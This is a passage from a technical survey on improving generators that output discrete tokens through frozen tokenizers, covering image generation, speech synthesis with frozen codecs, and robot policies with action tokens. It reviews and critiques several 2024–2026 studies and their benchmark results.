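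The straight-through estimator, which tokenizer builders use to get past the quantizer, can also be applied here. Let h be a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other, and let s be the vector of softmax probabilities. The decoder receives

y = s + sg(h − s)

where sg again marks a value that training treats as a constant. The value of y is exactly h, so the decoder sees a single real token. But the gradient flows through s, as though the decoder had received a blend of codewords.

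This substitution can push the generator toward a worse token. Suppose a token sets the brightness of one pixel. Token A gives 0, token B gives 1, and the target is 0.4. The squared error is 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so A is the better choice. If the generator picks A, the slope of the error there is 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8, so a slightly brighter pixel would reduce the error. The estimator therefore raises the score of B, the only brighter token, even though B has the larger error.

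Reinforcement learning avoids this by comparing real tokens. It relies on the identity

∇E[R(x)] = E[R(x)·∇log π(x)]

where R(x) is the reward for sequence x. The right-hand side needs the reward as a number and the gradient of the generator's own probabilities, but no gradient of the decoder. In the example, the generator samples both tokens, receives −0.16 for A and −0.36 for B, and makes A more likely. The drawback is noise, because the method learns only from the tokens it happens to sample. Drawing eight sets per image and comparing them with each other reduces that noise.

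### Training the generator or the decoder

Liao and colleagues compared four ways to continue training LlamaGen-XXL. Lower FID is better.

| Training | Minutes | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.36 | 2.37 |
| Decoder, 100 steps | 18 | 14.26 | 2.72 |
| Decoder, 10,000 steps | 207 | 22.99 | 4.31 |
| Generator, straight-through estimator | 381 | 11.46 | 4.17 |
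| Generator, VA-π | 25 | 7.65 | 2.28 |

The last column uses classifier-free guidance, a common sampling method. At each position, the generator computes one set of token scores with the prompt or class label, ℓ, and another without it, ℓ₀. It then samples from the scores

ℓ₀ + s·(ℓ − ℓ₀)

With s above 1, this exaggerates whatever the label adds. The comparison used s = 1.75.

Before VA-π training, guidance lowers the model's FID from 14.36 to 2.37 without changing the weights or the decoder. Most of the original gap therefore came from the choice of tokens, because the same tokenizer could already produce images with much better statistics. Guidance also leaves little for VA-π to improve, as training lowers FID by 6.71 points without guidance but only 0.09 with it. For LlamaGen-XL, FID with guidance got slightly worse after training, rising from 2.79 to 2.94.

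Training and guidance apparently correct many of the same faults. After reinforcement learning, X-Omni's images were about equally good with and without guidance, while those of Emu3 and Janus-Pro became much worse without it. Training still has a practical advantage, because guidance requires two sets of scores for every token.

VA-π also brought small gains on GenEval, which tests whether an image matches the objects, colours, numbers and positions specified in the prompt. LlamaGen-XL's score rose from 0.306 to 0.339, and that of a small Janus-Pro model rose from 0.725 to 0.744. For LlamaGen, the improvement depended on replacing some context tokens with random ones. The score was 0.339 when half were replaced, but 0.302 when none were, slightly below the original model's score.

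### When tuning the decoder helps

Qiu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about decoders. They trained only the decoder to cope with the generator's mistakes, and this improved FID, measured with guidance, for every system they tried. Besides the gain described earlier for their own tokenizer, RobusTok, they reduced FID from 3.80 to 3.51 for a version of LlamaGen, from 3.84 to 3.68 for the GigaTok tokenizer, and from 1.87 to 1.68 for a diffusion model with a continuous tokenizer.

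Training a decoder on generated tokens is difficult because a newly generated image has no correct version to compare the decoder's output with. Qiu and colleagues therefore start from a real image's tokens and let the generator replace only some of them. The decoder learns to recover the original image from this mix. The share of real tokens that remains is the preservation ratio. At a ratio of 0.95, the generator replaces about 13 of 256 tokens.

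LlamaGen's original decoder had an FID of 3.80. After ten passes through the training data, FID improved to 3.51 at a ratio of 0.95 and 3.77 at 0.9, but worsened to 4.06 at 0.8 and 4.60 at 0.7. The same kind of training can therefore help or harm the same tokenizer, depending on how closely the tokens match the target.

Differences in decoder training help reconcile the two studies. When Liao and colleagues trained their decoder, the generator sampled every token, with the real image's tokens as context. Their loss included only pixel and perceptual errors, whereas Qiu and colleagues also kept the adversarial loss.

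The mathematics of squared error suggests why this would blur images. For a given set of tokens x, the output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the images that could lie behind those tokens:

D(x) = E[I|x]

If the same tokens are equally likely to come from a photograph with a dark stripe on the left or one with the stripe on the right, the decoder minimizes expected squared error by outputting their average. That image has two grey stripes and looks like neither photograph. The less information the tokens carry about the original, the more images the decoder averages. Liao and colleagues observed this kind of smoothing during the longer run, when the decoder's reconstruction error kept falling but its images lost texture and their FID rose.

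If most tokens are real, they nearly determine the photograph, so there is little to average. An adversarial loss also discourages blur. This explanation is likely, but it is untested because the two studies used different generators and settings, and neither varied these factors together. It also fits the short decoder run, which made almost no difference without guidance and made results somewhat worse with guidance.

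Decoder tuning and generator training fix different faults. Decoder tuning can correct a fault that appears in every image, such as dull colours. If a generator often picks the wrong tokens for a dog's leg, it needs training to pick better ones, because a tuned decoder can only soften the result. Neither method can recover small lettering that the tokens don't distinguish.

A builder can also prepare a tokenizer for the generator's mistakes before freezing it. When Qiu and colleagues trained RobusTok, they swapped the tokens of a tenth of the images in each batch for similar ones from the codebook, and trained the decoder to reconstruct the original images. RobusTok's reconstructions were slightly worse than those of a similar tokenizer with the same codebook size (an FID of 1.02 instead of 0.91), but a LlamaGen generator trained on RobusTok's tokens made better images (an FID of 3.51 instead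 of 4.13).

### Codebook coverage and variety

A generator can also fail by drawing the same few kinds of image repeatedly, sometimes because of the tokens it chooses. Recall estimates the share of real images that resemble something the generator draws. For LlamaGen-XXL, recall fell from 0.69 to 0.64 after VA-π training, and to 0.59 when the model used guidance without that training. Recall measures coverage more directly than the Inception Score, which Liao and colleagues cite when they describe their method as improving diversity. The tokenizer was the same in all three cases, so the model could still produce the images that became rarer.

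The codebook can cause a loss of variety that is harder to reverse. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to the common practice of taking a tokenizer's initial codewords from the outputs of an untrained encoder. That encoder maps very different images to nearly the same place, so the codewords begin in a tight cluster and may never spread out enough to cover everything the trained encoder can represent.

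They first demonstrated this with artificial data, drawing 10,000 points from ten separate clusters and training a tokenizer with 128 codewords. The codewords bunched together, and the reconstructed points covered only some of the ten clusters. This is a different problem from unused codewords, because a tokenizer can use every codeword regularly even when they all lie in one small region.

Their remedy, Deferred Quantization, first trains the encoder and decoder without a quantizer. Once the encoder has learned to separate different images, its outputs supply the initial codewords, and training continues with the quantizer in place. The method doesn't change the finished system's size or speed.

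Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 categories of photographs, using small versions of two generators, VAR and MaskGIT. Variety is the average perceptual difference between pairs of generated images. For VAR, variety rose from 0.633 to 0.667 and FID fell from 12.88 to 10.44. MaskGIT improved much less, with variety rising from 0.668 to 0.677 and FID falling from 14.75 to 14.60. Both generators still used discrete tokens, which supports the claim that the timing of quantization matters and that discrete tokens alone do not cause the loss.

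The theoretical argument is convincing for groups of data with no codewords nearby, but less so for groups with only a few. Suppose the data form K equally common groups, but only M of them have codewords nearby. The entropy of the output, which measures its variety, then cannot exceed log M, whereas the data have entropy log K. With ten groups and codewords near only four, the limit is 2 bits instead of 3.3, because the generator cannot reach the other six groups. Zhao and colleagues also assume that a group with fewer codewords appears less often in the output. But a generator sets its own token probabilities, so it can use a single codeword with any frequency. Having few codewords would limit the variety within a group but needn't make the group rare.

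Their measure of spread, the average distance between codewords, is also an imperfect guide to reconstruction quality. Deferred Quantization raised it from 1.19 to 7.56 in VAR's tokenizer and improved reconstruction. Adding SimVQ, a technique for bringing unused codewords into use, lowered the distance to 0.93 but improved reconstruction further. Distances may not be comparable between the two designs, since SimVQ passes all codewords through a shared linear layer that can rescale them.

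Results on about 6,700 photographs of the inside of the eye were mixed. The variety of VAR's images rose only from 0.390 to 0.401. MaskGIT's images showed no clear loss of variety, even though its tokenizer's codewords were tightly clustered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that eye photographs resemble each other too closely for the effect to show, in which case a narrow codebook may be enough for a task this limited.

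## Speech models with a frozen codec

Speech conveys words, the speaker's voice and prosody (pitch, stress and rhythm). A model that outputs speech tokens can get every word right and still sound like the wrong person or ask a question in the tone of a statement. Whether post-training can correct these faults depends on what information the tokens encode and what other inputs the decoder receives.

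### Acoustic and semantic tokens

A codec is a tokenizer for sound. Acoustic tokens come from codecs that learn to rebuild their input, as most image tokenizers do, so they keep some information about everything in the recording, including the speaker's voice and the background noise. Semantic tokens come from networks that learn to transcribe speech or to predict hidden stretches of it. One common method groups the features of such a network, for example HuBERT, into clusters and uses the number of the nearest cluster as the token. The features mostly reflect which speech sounds are present, so the tokens resemble a rough phonetic spelling.

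Acoustic codecs usually need several tokens for each moment of sound. Many use residual quantization, in which each codebook encodes what the previous ones missed. Let r₀ be the encoder's output for one moment. Codebook i picks the codeword cᵢ nearest to the current remainder and subtracts it:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ

The decoder takes the sum of the chosen codewords as input. To encode the number 37, the encoder would pick 40 from a first codebook of multiples of ten and −3 from a second codebook of the whole numbers from −5 to 5.

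Mimi, the codec of the conversational system Moshi, normally encodes every 80 milliseconds of sound with eight codebooks of 2,048 codewords each. Its 16,384 codewords allow 2⁸⁸ combinations at each step, or 1,100 bits per second. Later codebooks depend on earlier ones, so a model typically has to generate the tokens in stages. *Universal Speech Token Learning via Low-Bitrate Neural Codec and Pretrained Representations* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses group quantization, which splits the vector for each moment into parts and quantizes them separately, so a model can predict all of that moment's tokens together.

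### What the tokens lose

*Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2025) measured how semantic tokens respond to prosody by altering the pitch or loudness of recorded sentences and counting how many tokens changed. With HuBERT features and 2,000 clusters, raising a word's pitch by 15% changed about 9% of its tokens, compared with 6% for 100 clusters. Making a whole sentence louder changed almost no tokens in three of the four networks tested, probably because those networks normalize volume.

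If a loud and a quiet version of a sentence produce the same tokens, no decoder can tell from the tokens which one it was. Different tokens don't prove that a decoder could tell, because the change may not follow any pattern it could use, and Onda and colleagues name this as a limit of their method. Semantic tokens also vary with the speaker. In the same setting, readings of the same sentence by different people differed in about 56% of their tokens, although differences in pronunciation probably account for part of that.

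Sanders, Li and colleagues (2025) tested recovery directly in *Segmentation-Variant Codebooks for Preservation of Paralinguistic and Prosodic Information*. They trained a separate decoder for each kind of input and had it rebuild expressive speech. They then tested whether software could recognize the speaking style and the words in the rebuilt speech.

| Decoder input | Bits per second | Style recognized | Word errors |
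|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recording) | – | 88.4% | 12.9% |
| Continuous HuBERT features | – | 74.7% | 13.4% |
| Tokens, 500 clusters | 448 | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Tokens, 2,000 clusters | 548 | 31.6% | 18.6% |
| Tokens, four codebooks of 500 | 545 | 41.2% | 17.5% |

Most of the style is lost in the quantizer, since the continuous features from the same network preserve far more of it. The last row shows the method Sanders and colleagues propose, which has separate codebooks for short frames, single speech sounds, words and whole utterances. It averages the features over each unit before quantizing them.

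A classifier trying to find the stressed words scored 0.34 (out of 1) when averaging came before quantization and 0.12 when quantization came first. This is probably because differences between speech sounds dominate the features of a single frame, so the clusters mostly separate sounds. Averaging over a word cancels some of those differences and lets the clusters separate stressed words from unstressed ones. The method finds word boundaries using a transcript aligned with the recording, but a model generating new speech would have to supply the boundaries itself.

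Acoustic tokens should preserve more prosody, but the evidence on Mimi is hard to interpret. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) made 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time", varying the length, pitch and pitch glide of the last syllable. A classifier given the tokens identified the length correctly 92.3% of the time, the pitch 15.5% and the glide 8.1%. The result for length may be trivial, because a longer syllable fills more tokens. The result for pitch is better than it looks, because the classifier had to pick the exact step on a scale of about 40, where guessing would succeed about 2.5% of the time and an answer 10 hertz off counted as wrong. The classifier also treated token numbers as unrelated labels, whereas Mimi's decoder uses the codewords behind them.

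Mimi's designers intended the first codebook to carry linguistic content and the other seven to carry acoustic detail. When Ballier and colleagues replaced the first codebook's tokens with arbitrary numbers, the speech sounded much the same, so the other codebooks evidently carry the words too.

Before freezing the codec, builders can influence what its semantic tokens preserve. In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained their tokenizer to recognize emotions and analyse speakers as well as to transcribe speech, so that the tokens would capture more of the delivery.

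### What the decoder fills in

A decoder has to give every sentence some intonation, even if the tokens specify none. If "You're leaving" yields the same tokens as a statement and as a question, the decoder may produce the wrong intonation, just as an image decoder may draw "Tuesday" for "Thursday". Listeners who rate only naturalness would not notice the error, so a tester has to compare the output with the original recording or the intended meaning.

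Many decoders also receive a short sample of the target speaker and copy some of its prosody. Jiang and colleagues argue that this recovers fine details such as intonation poorly, particularly when the sample and the new sentence are in different languages. A sample can show the speaker's usual pitch, but not which word to stress in a new sentence.

### A voice that the decoder sets

CosyVoice 2, a speech system from Alibaba, leaves the speaker's voice largely to the decoder. As Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *CosyVoice 2*, it produces speech in four steps:

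1. The user supplies a text and a short reference recording of the voice to imitate.
2. The upstream model reads the text, the transcript of the reference and the reference's tokens. It emits 25 semantic tokens for each second of new speech.
3. A flow-matching model, which gradually turns noise into a spectrogram, receives those tokens. It also receives the reference recording and a speaker embedding, a vector that summarizes a voice.
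4. A vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

In the second step, the upstream model imitates the reference's accent, emotion and rhythm. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's, enters in the third step. The first CosyVoice also gave the speaker embedding to the upstream model, but the developers removed that input because it harmed prosody and speech in other languages.

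If g is the decoder, v the speaker embedding and r the reference recording, the reachable set is

R(v, r) = { g(s, v, r) : s ∈ Vⁿ }

Upstream training changes only s. A user can change the voice without any training by supplying a different recording, which replaces the whole set. If a builder fixed v and r permanently, the voice would become a fixed trait.

Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, tested how much the upstream model controls. They trained only that part of CosyVoice 2, using a reward model that takes tokens instead of audio as input. A smooth approximation to sampling let the reward's gradient reach the upstream model directly. The character error rate in Chinese fell from 1.56% to 0.78%, and the word error rate in English fell from 2.75% to 1.89%. Emotional expression also improved, with a classifier recognizing intended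 sadness in 76% of Chinese samples, up from 52%.

Sound quality barely changed. One run rewarded tokens typical of poor recordings, with a target quality score of 2 on a five-point scale. The score predicted from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the score of the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The flow-matching model and the vocoder were trained on clean speech, so they cleaned up the noise encoded in the tokens. Gao and colleagues report that age and gender were especially hard to control, but give no figures.

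The tokens contained information about the speaker, since the reward model could identify a speaker's gender from them 92.5% of the time. But the decoder apparently relies on the embedding and the reference recording instead, so a richer codebook alone might not solve the problem.

The experiment does not prove that noisy speech or a different voice is unreachable. The reward scored tokens, so training never selected for sequences that would change the finished sound. A direct search through the decoder for such sequences would be a stronger test.

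### Training the two halves separately

CosyVoice 3 divides the work in the same way. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained CosyVoice 3's flow-matching model with reinforcement learning and combined it with two versions of the upstream model, one of which had already had reinforcement learning for intelligibility. The similarity scores below compare the output with the reference speaker, using a network that played no part in the training.

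| Reinforcement learning | Chinese character errors | English word errors | Chinese speaker similarity | English speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20% | 2.42% | 0.777 | 0.701 |
| Upstream model only | 0.87% | 1.70% | 0.776 | 0.693 |
| Decoder only | 1.26% | 2.49% | 0.804 | 0.743 |
| Both | 0.85% | 1.83% | 0.803 | 0.737 |

Upstream training reduced errors and decoder training made the voice more accurate, but each had little effect on the other measure. The decoder had trained only on tokens from the original upstream model, yet it worked equally well with the improved one.

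The division follows from the architecture. F5-TTS has no upstream token model and generates sound features directly from text. The same kind of training reduced its Chinese character error rate from 1.81% to 1.55% and raised speaker similarity from 0.760 to 0.777. *GROW* (2026) reports similar gains on both measures for DiTAR, which generates continuous features instead of tokens. DiTAR's average word error rate fell from 2.02% to 1.56%, and its speaker similarity rose from 0.676 to 0.715.

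The upstream model's reward did not target similarity, so the table alone does not rule out improving the voice through upstream training. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier system, Seed-TTS, was trained with rewards for both word accuracy and similarity, but its noticeable gains were mainly in word accuracy. This result and the failed attempts to control age and gender make it likely that the upstream model has little influence on timbre.

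Upstream reinforcement learning has some effect on measured similarity. The English similarity score of a larger CosyVoice 3 model fell from 0.720 to 0.695 after this training, perhaps because such scores also depend on accent and rhythm.

The choice of codebook matters more. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared tokenizers that emit 12.5 tokens per second. Enlarging the codebook from 6,561 to 19,683 entries raised Chinese speaker similarity from 72% to 83% and cut the character error rate from 2.59% to 1.48%. The decoder evidently uses the tokens to help reproduce a voice, even though it also has the reference recording.

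Upstream training can also damage prosody that the tokens can express. Xiang and colleagues found that speech consistently became less natural and expressive as they pushed error rates lower. A reward for correct words favours clear, even delivery, so training makes livelier token sequences less likely. Because the codec has not changed, further training can make them likely again. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) uses up to three rounds of preference optimization to do this. Xiang and colleagues instead added rewards for plausible pauses and for variety.

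### Passing more than tokens to the decoder

In Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the successor to CosyVoice 3, the upstream model still predicts tokens, but the flow-matching model no longer relies on them alone. It reads the upstream model's hidden states, which are continuous vectors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* that the tokens could carry at most about 198 bits per second, compared with 317 in CosyVoice 3. The hidden states can carry additional information about prosody and the speaker.

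This removes the guarantee that upstream training cannot add outputs. Two hidden states that lead to the same token may now produce different sounds, and training can create hidden states that did not occur before. The set of possible outputs therefore depends on the upstream weights, even if the decoder stays frozen.

The developers still train the halves mostly for different purposes. After a period of joint training, they apply reinforcement learning to the upstream model with the decoder frozen, using rewards for pronunciation, length, variety and prosody. They then freeze the upstream model and train the decoder to reproduce voices from poor recordings, and finally to improve similarity and sound quality. The upstream rewards depend only on the tokens, so a change in hidden states that altered the sound but not the tokens would not affect them.

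### Tokens that can carry any voice

Llasa-1B emits acoustic tokens that its codec turns directly into sound, so the model determines the voice as well as the words. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llasa-1B and CosyVoice 2 with the same reward for intelligible speech while keeping both decoders frozen. The character error rate in Chinese fell from 7.73% to 1.30% for Llasa-1B and from 1.41% to 1.07% for CosyVoice 2.

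Speaker similarity in Chinese rose from 0.636 to 0.669 for Llasa-1B and stayed at 0.753 for CosyVoice 2. This is consistent with the difference between the two models' designs, but Liu and colleagues suspect that Llasa-1B's many mispronunciations had made its original similarity score unreliable. In English, where Llasa-1B had made fewer errors, its similarity hardly changed (0.578 to 0.580). The training did not reward similarity, so the experiment does not show how much upstream training could improve Llasa-1B's voice.

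A model that controls the voice of its output can produce the wrong voice. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that produces speech directly, describes rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if the voice departs from the chosen one. Training can make imitation rare, but the model can still produce other voices, so the separate check is useful. A decoder with one permanent voice could also serve as a safeguard, because it would make imitation much harder.

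Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is designed to imitate voices, even from noisy or echoing recordings. The reference recording largely determines the output voice, so a rule about whose voice the system may use has to apply to that recording. Chen and colleagues recommend checking that speakers have consented, restricting access and, where it works, watermarking the output. They also warn that a system that works with poor recordings makes it easier to clone a voice without permission.

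## Robot policies with action tokens

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Many output action tokens, which a frozen decoder turns into arm movements. Such a model may drop a cup because no tokens describe the right grip, or because it picks the wrong tokens. In the experiment that separates these causes most directly, the choice of tokens accounted for most of the differences in success.

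### Turning motion into tokens

OpenVLA, an open model that many researchers build on, emits seven tokens at each control step. Three set the movement of the robot's hand, three set its rotation and one sets the gripper. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) explains that fine-tuning gives these meanings to tokens that originally stood for English text. Each token selects one of 256 bins, so a step can carry at most 56 bits. *SCALE* (2026) describes another model that uses one token for movement, with 4,096 options, one for rotation, also with 4,096, and one for the gripper, with 2. Each step can carry at most 25 bits, so this model can represent far fewer distinct motions.

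Most current models predict a chunk, a short series of future actions, and carry out some or all of it before processing new camera images. Binning a chunk produces a very long token sequence. In *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a chunk of 32 steps needs 224 bin tokens. Generating them took 517 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100 processor, compared with 27 milliseconds for eight learned tokens.

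A policy can still complete tasks without predicting many of those tokens. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict only the first 8 of the 56 bin tokens in an eight-step chunk and filled in the rest from the closest match in the training data. It succeeded in 51.0% of attempts on a set of simulated tasks, compared with 67.7% for a policy that predicted all 56.

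FAST, a widely used alternative, describes the shape of a motion instead of each position. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each dimension of the chunk. For a motion with values a₀ to a_{T−1}, the coefficients are

cᵤ = √(2/T) · αᵤ · Σₜ aₜ · cos(π(2t + 1)u / 2T)

where α₀ is 1/√2 and every other αᵤ is 1. The first coefficient is proportional to the average position, and later ones describe faster and faster wiggles. The steady motion 1, 2, 3, 4 has coefficients of about 5, −2.23, 0 and −0.16. Rounding them to 5, −2, 0 and 0 and reversing the transform gives 1.19, 1.96, 3.04 and 3.81, so two non-zero numbers describe the motion fairly well. FAST then uses byte-pair encoding to merge common runs of rounded coefficients into single tokens.

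Some sequences of FAST tokens cannot be decoded. A 32-step chunk with seven dimensions needs exactly 224 coefficients, but a policy can emit tokens that unpack to 223. Liu and colleagues report that this made their FAST policies unstable. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) discarded such sequences and reran the model, which they found was rarely necessary.

Learned tokenizers use an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder, like the image tokenizers described earlier. VQ-VLA encodes each window of five steps with four codebooks of 256 codewords. OAT, built by Liu and colleagues, represents 32 steps with eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. It rounds four numbers per token to 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which gives the 1,000 combinations. Training hides a random number of the last tokens from the decoder, so the first tokens come to describe the overall motion and the later ones add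 detail.

The order of the tokens matters for learning. On the LIBERO benchmark of simulated household tasks, OAT policies succeeded in 11.7% of attempts when the decoder received one token, 39.8% with two, 46.4% with four and 56.3% with all eight. A version with the same capacity, trained without hiding any tokens, succeeded in 35.2%.

Capacity is also a poor guide to success across tokenizers, as results on LIBERO from two studies show:

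| Study | Tokenizer | Steps per chunk | Tokens per chunk | Capacity per chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Binning | 32 | 224 | 1,792 bits | 14.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | FAST | 32 | about 44 | varies | 23.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | OAT | 32 | 8 | 80 bits | 56.3% |
| Shirai and colleagues | Binning | 10 | 70 | 560 bits | 89.5% |
| Shirai and colleagues | FAST, rebuilt | 10 | varies | varies | 92.4% |
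| Shirai and colleagues | VQ-VLA, refitted | 10 | 8 | 64 bits | 82.8% |

Binning did worst in one study and nearly matched the best method in the other. Shirai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with about 3 billion parameters, used shorter chunks and averaged over four groups of tasks. Since 256 bins reproduce motions very accurately, the 14.4% probably reflects the difficulty of predicting 224 tokens correctly. A better upstream model or shorter chunks can reduce that difficulty.

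### The Compression Gap

Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, argues that action tokens prevent a robot from benefiting from better vision. Let O be the camera images, Z the vectors that a vision encoder extracts from them, T the tokens and A the actions. The information reaches the actions only through the tokens, so the data-processing inequality and the capacity formula give

I(O;A) ≤ I(Z;T) ≤ 8 · log₂1000 ≈ 80 bits

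If the action tokens already carry all the information they can, a better encoder cannot increase the information in the actions. A policy that outputs continuous actions doesn't have this limit, so it should benefit from a better encoder.

Shiba tested this prediction by comparing OAT with Diffusion Policy, which gradually refines random noise into a continuous chunk. Both used the same type of network in a medium and a large size. Each was trained once with a small vision encoder, ResNet-18, and again with SigLIP, a much richer encoder pretrained on images and text from the web. The test used ten LIBERO tasks, with 50 training demonstrations per task.

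| Policy | Size | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Medium | 36.4% | 57.6% | 21.2 |
| Diffusion Policy | Large | 44.0% | 70.0% | 26.0 |
| OAT | Medium | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
| OAT | Large | 48.0% | 58.4% | 10.4 |

The difference was larger with two other encoders. The medium Diffusion Policy reached 62.8% with SigLIP 2 and 63.8% with DINOv2, while OAT, the token policy, scored 44.2% and 51.0%. OAT was 17.4 points ahead with the weakest encoder but 12.8 points behind with DINOv2.

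In a third experiment, Shiba tried larger codebooks, retraining the tokenizer and the policy for each one. If the codebook limits how much a better encoder helps, enlarging it should increase the benefit.

| Codewords | Capacity per chunk | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 bits | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
| 1,920 | 87 bits | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.2 |
| 4,375 | 97 bits | 54.6% | 58.6% | 4.0 |

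Shiba treats the gain of 15.2 points as causal evidence that the codebook was the bottleneck.

### Whether 80 bits is the limit

The codebook experiment does not support that conclusion well. The gain from better vision rose at 1,920 codewords but almost disappeared again at 4,375, even though capacity was higher. The rise at 1,920 also occurred because the ResNet-18 policy got worse, while the SigLIP policy barely changed. The data-processing inequality does not explain why relaxing a bottleneck would make a policy worse.

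The drop to 42.6% may be the result of a bad training run. Liu and colleagues tested the same codebook sizes on LIBERO with five random seeds and found average success rates of 56.3%, 54.6% and 46.9%. Success was lowest at the largest size, not the middle one. They attribute this to tokens being harder to predict when the vocabulary is larger.

Shiba trained each policy once, tested it six times during training and reported the highest score. Each test had 500 attempts, so random variation alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 3 points, and the medium OAT policy's gain of 3.6 points is hardly larger. Training adds more variation. When Chen and colleagues trained the same policy with ten different seeds on one fixed tokenizer, its success rate on one task ranged from 44.3% to 61.0%.

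The best evidence for a ceiling is that OAT with SigLIP scored between 57.4% and 58.6% in all four settings, while Diffusion Policy with the same encoder reached 70.0%. Something seems to have held the token policy back, but if it were an 80-bit limit, 17 extra bits should have raised the score by more than 1.2 points. The policy may instead have had trouble predicting the right tokens, which would also explain why SigLIP 2 gave a lower score than the much simpler ResNet-18.

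The experiment doesn't show that the policy used all 80 bits. Tokens carry less information than their capacity if some combinations are rare or predictable. Shiba would have had to measure the tokens' distribution to find out how much information they carried.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) estimates that single actions in LIBERO demonstrations carry about 38 of the 56 bits that OpenVLA's bins can encode (26 of 38.8 nats). This shows that a third of the nominal capacity can go unused. Tai measured each of the seven action dimensions separately, so the estimate is too high if they vary together. It also can't be compared directly with OAT's 80 bits for 32 steps, because successive actions are similar and a chunk carries much less than 32 times the information in one step.

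A policy may also need far less information than the demonstrations contain. Tai estimates that on one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's actions shared only about 7.5 nats of information with the demonstrated actions, although the model's reported success rate on those tasks is 95.4%. Many slightly different motions can pick up the same bowl, so a robot can succeed without copying the demonstrator closely.

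All of Shiba's policies learned from demonstrations from the start, so the experiment did not test whether post-training could raise the 57.4%. Reinforcement learning could improve the choice of tokens even if better vision did not.

### How much error a task tolerates

Chen and colleagues compared 22 learned tokenizers on three simulated benchmarks. In their main comparison, every tokenizer encoded eight steps as eight tokens from a vocabulary of 128, a capacity of 56 bits, and only the tokenizer's design differed.

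They first measured how much error the tasks can tolerate without any tokens. They took a policy that outputs continuous actions and added random noise between −ε and ε to its three movement and three rotation values, leaving the gripper alone. The average size of such noise is ε/2, so the mean error over all seven values is

(6/7) · (ε/2) = 3ε/7

On Robomimic, a benchmark with a simulated arm, a mean error of 0.03 in the units of the robot's commands made little difference. Success fell from 97.0% to 93.7% at picking up a can, stayed at 100% at lifting a cube, and rose from 79.0% to 82.0% at fitting a square nut onto a peg. At a mean error of about 0.13, success fell to 17.3% for the can, 64.3% for the cube and 2.7% for the nut. The tolerable error therefore depends on the task. Chen and colleagues use a rough threshold of 0.04 for Robomimic.

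Policies did badly when the tokenizer's error was well above the threshold, but below it, a smaller error did not predict greater success. Within one large group of tokenizers, policies tended to do better when the tokenizer's error was larger, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.50 between error and success on the three tasks.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, also found that the most accurate tokenizer did not produce the best policy. They compared three ways of compressing a 16-step chunk into 14 tokens. A small neural network had the lowest squared error, 0.0053, and its policy succeeded in 82.7% of attempts. The cosine transform that FAST uses had the highest error, 0.0091, and the highest success rate, 86.2%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the demonstrations vary most, had an error of 0.0083 and a success rate of 80.0%.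 They repeated the cosine transform and principal component analysis with three training seeds. The cosine transform was 3 points better on average but worse in one of the three runs, so the evidence for its advantage is weak.

More bits did not reliably raise success rates either. Chen and colleagues varied the capacity of an eight-step chunk from 21 to 80 bits, and reconstruction error generally fell as capacity rose. But one of their three designs did best on every task with only 21 bits, or 2.6 bits per step. OAT uses a similar 2.5 bits per step (80 bits for 32 steps). The tasks differ, but a policy can evidently work with so few bits per step.

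Capacity can still matter when a few tokens describe a long motion. With 56 bits per chunk, the average error rose from 0.025 for eight steps to 0.044 for 32 steps, just above the threshold, and average success fell from 63.3% to 50.9%. Long predictions alone do not explain the fall, because a continuous policy performed well even when predicting 64 steps, as long as it carried out only the first 8 or 12. Shiba's chunks also had 32 steps, so a tokenizer limit is more plausible there than the codebook experiment suggests.

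### Replaying a good policy through the tokenizer

To distinguish failures caused by the tokenizer from those caused by poor token choices, Chen and colleagues encoded and decoded the actions of a good continuous policy with a frozen tokenizer, then had the simulated robot carry out the decoded actions. This round-trip test measures task success instead of the distance between the original and decoded actions. The policy observes the result of each decoded chunk, so it can correct small errors in the next one.

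The replay covered 273 tokenizer configurations, 63 of which also had results from a policy that predicted the tokens itself. Nearly every tokenizer did better in the replay. Replay success was consistently fairly high for each task, while the success of the token policies varied widely. For most of these tokenizers, then, the vocabulary contained good enough tokens, but the token policy failed to choose them.

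Some of the gap may have nothing to do with tokens, because the continuous policy may have been better at the tasks in general. The comparison is also limited to short tasks and 63 tokenizers from only two families. Still, a developer can easily repeat the test on another system, and it is a natural first step before attributing a robot's failures to a frozen tokenizer.

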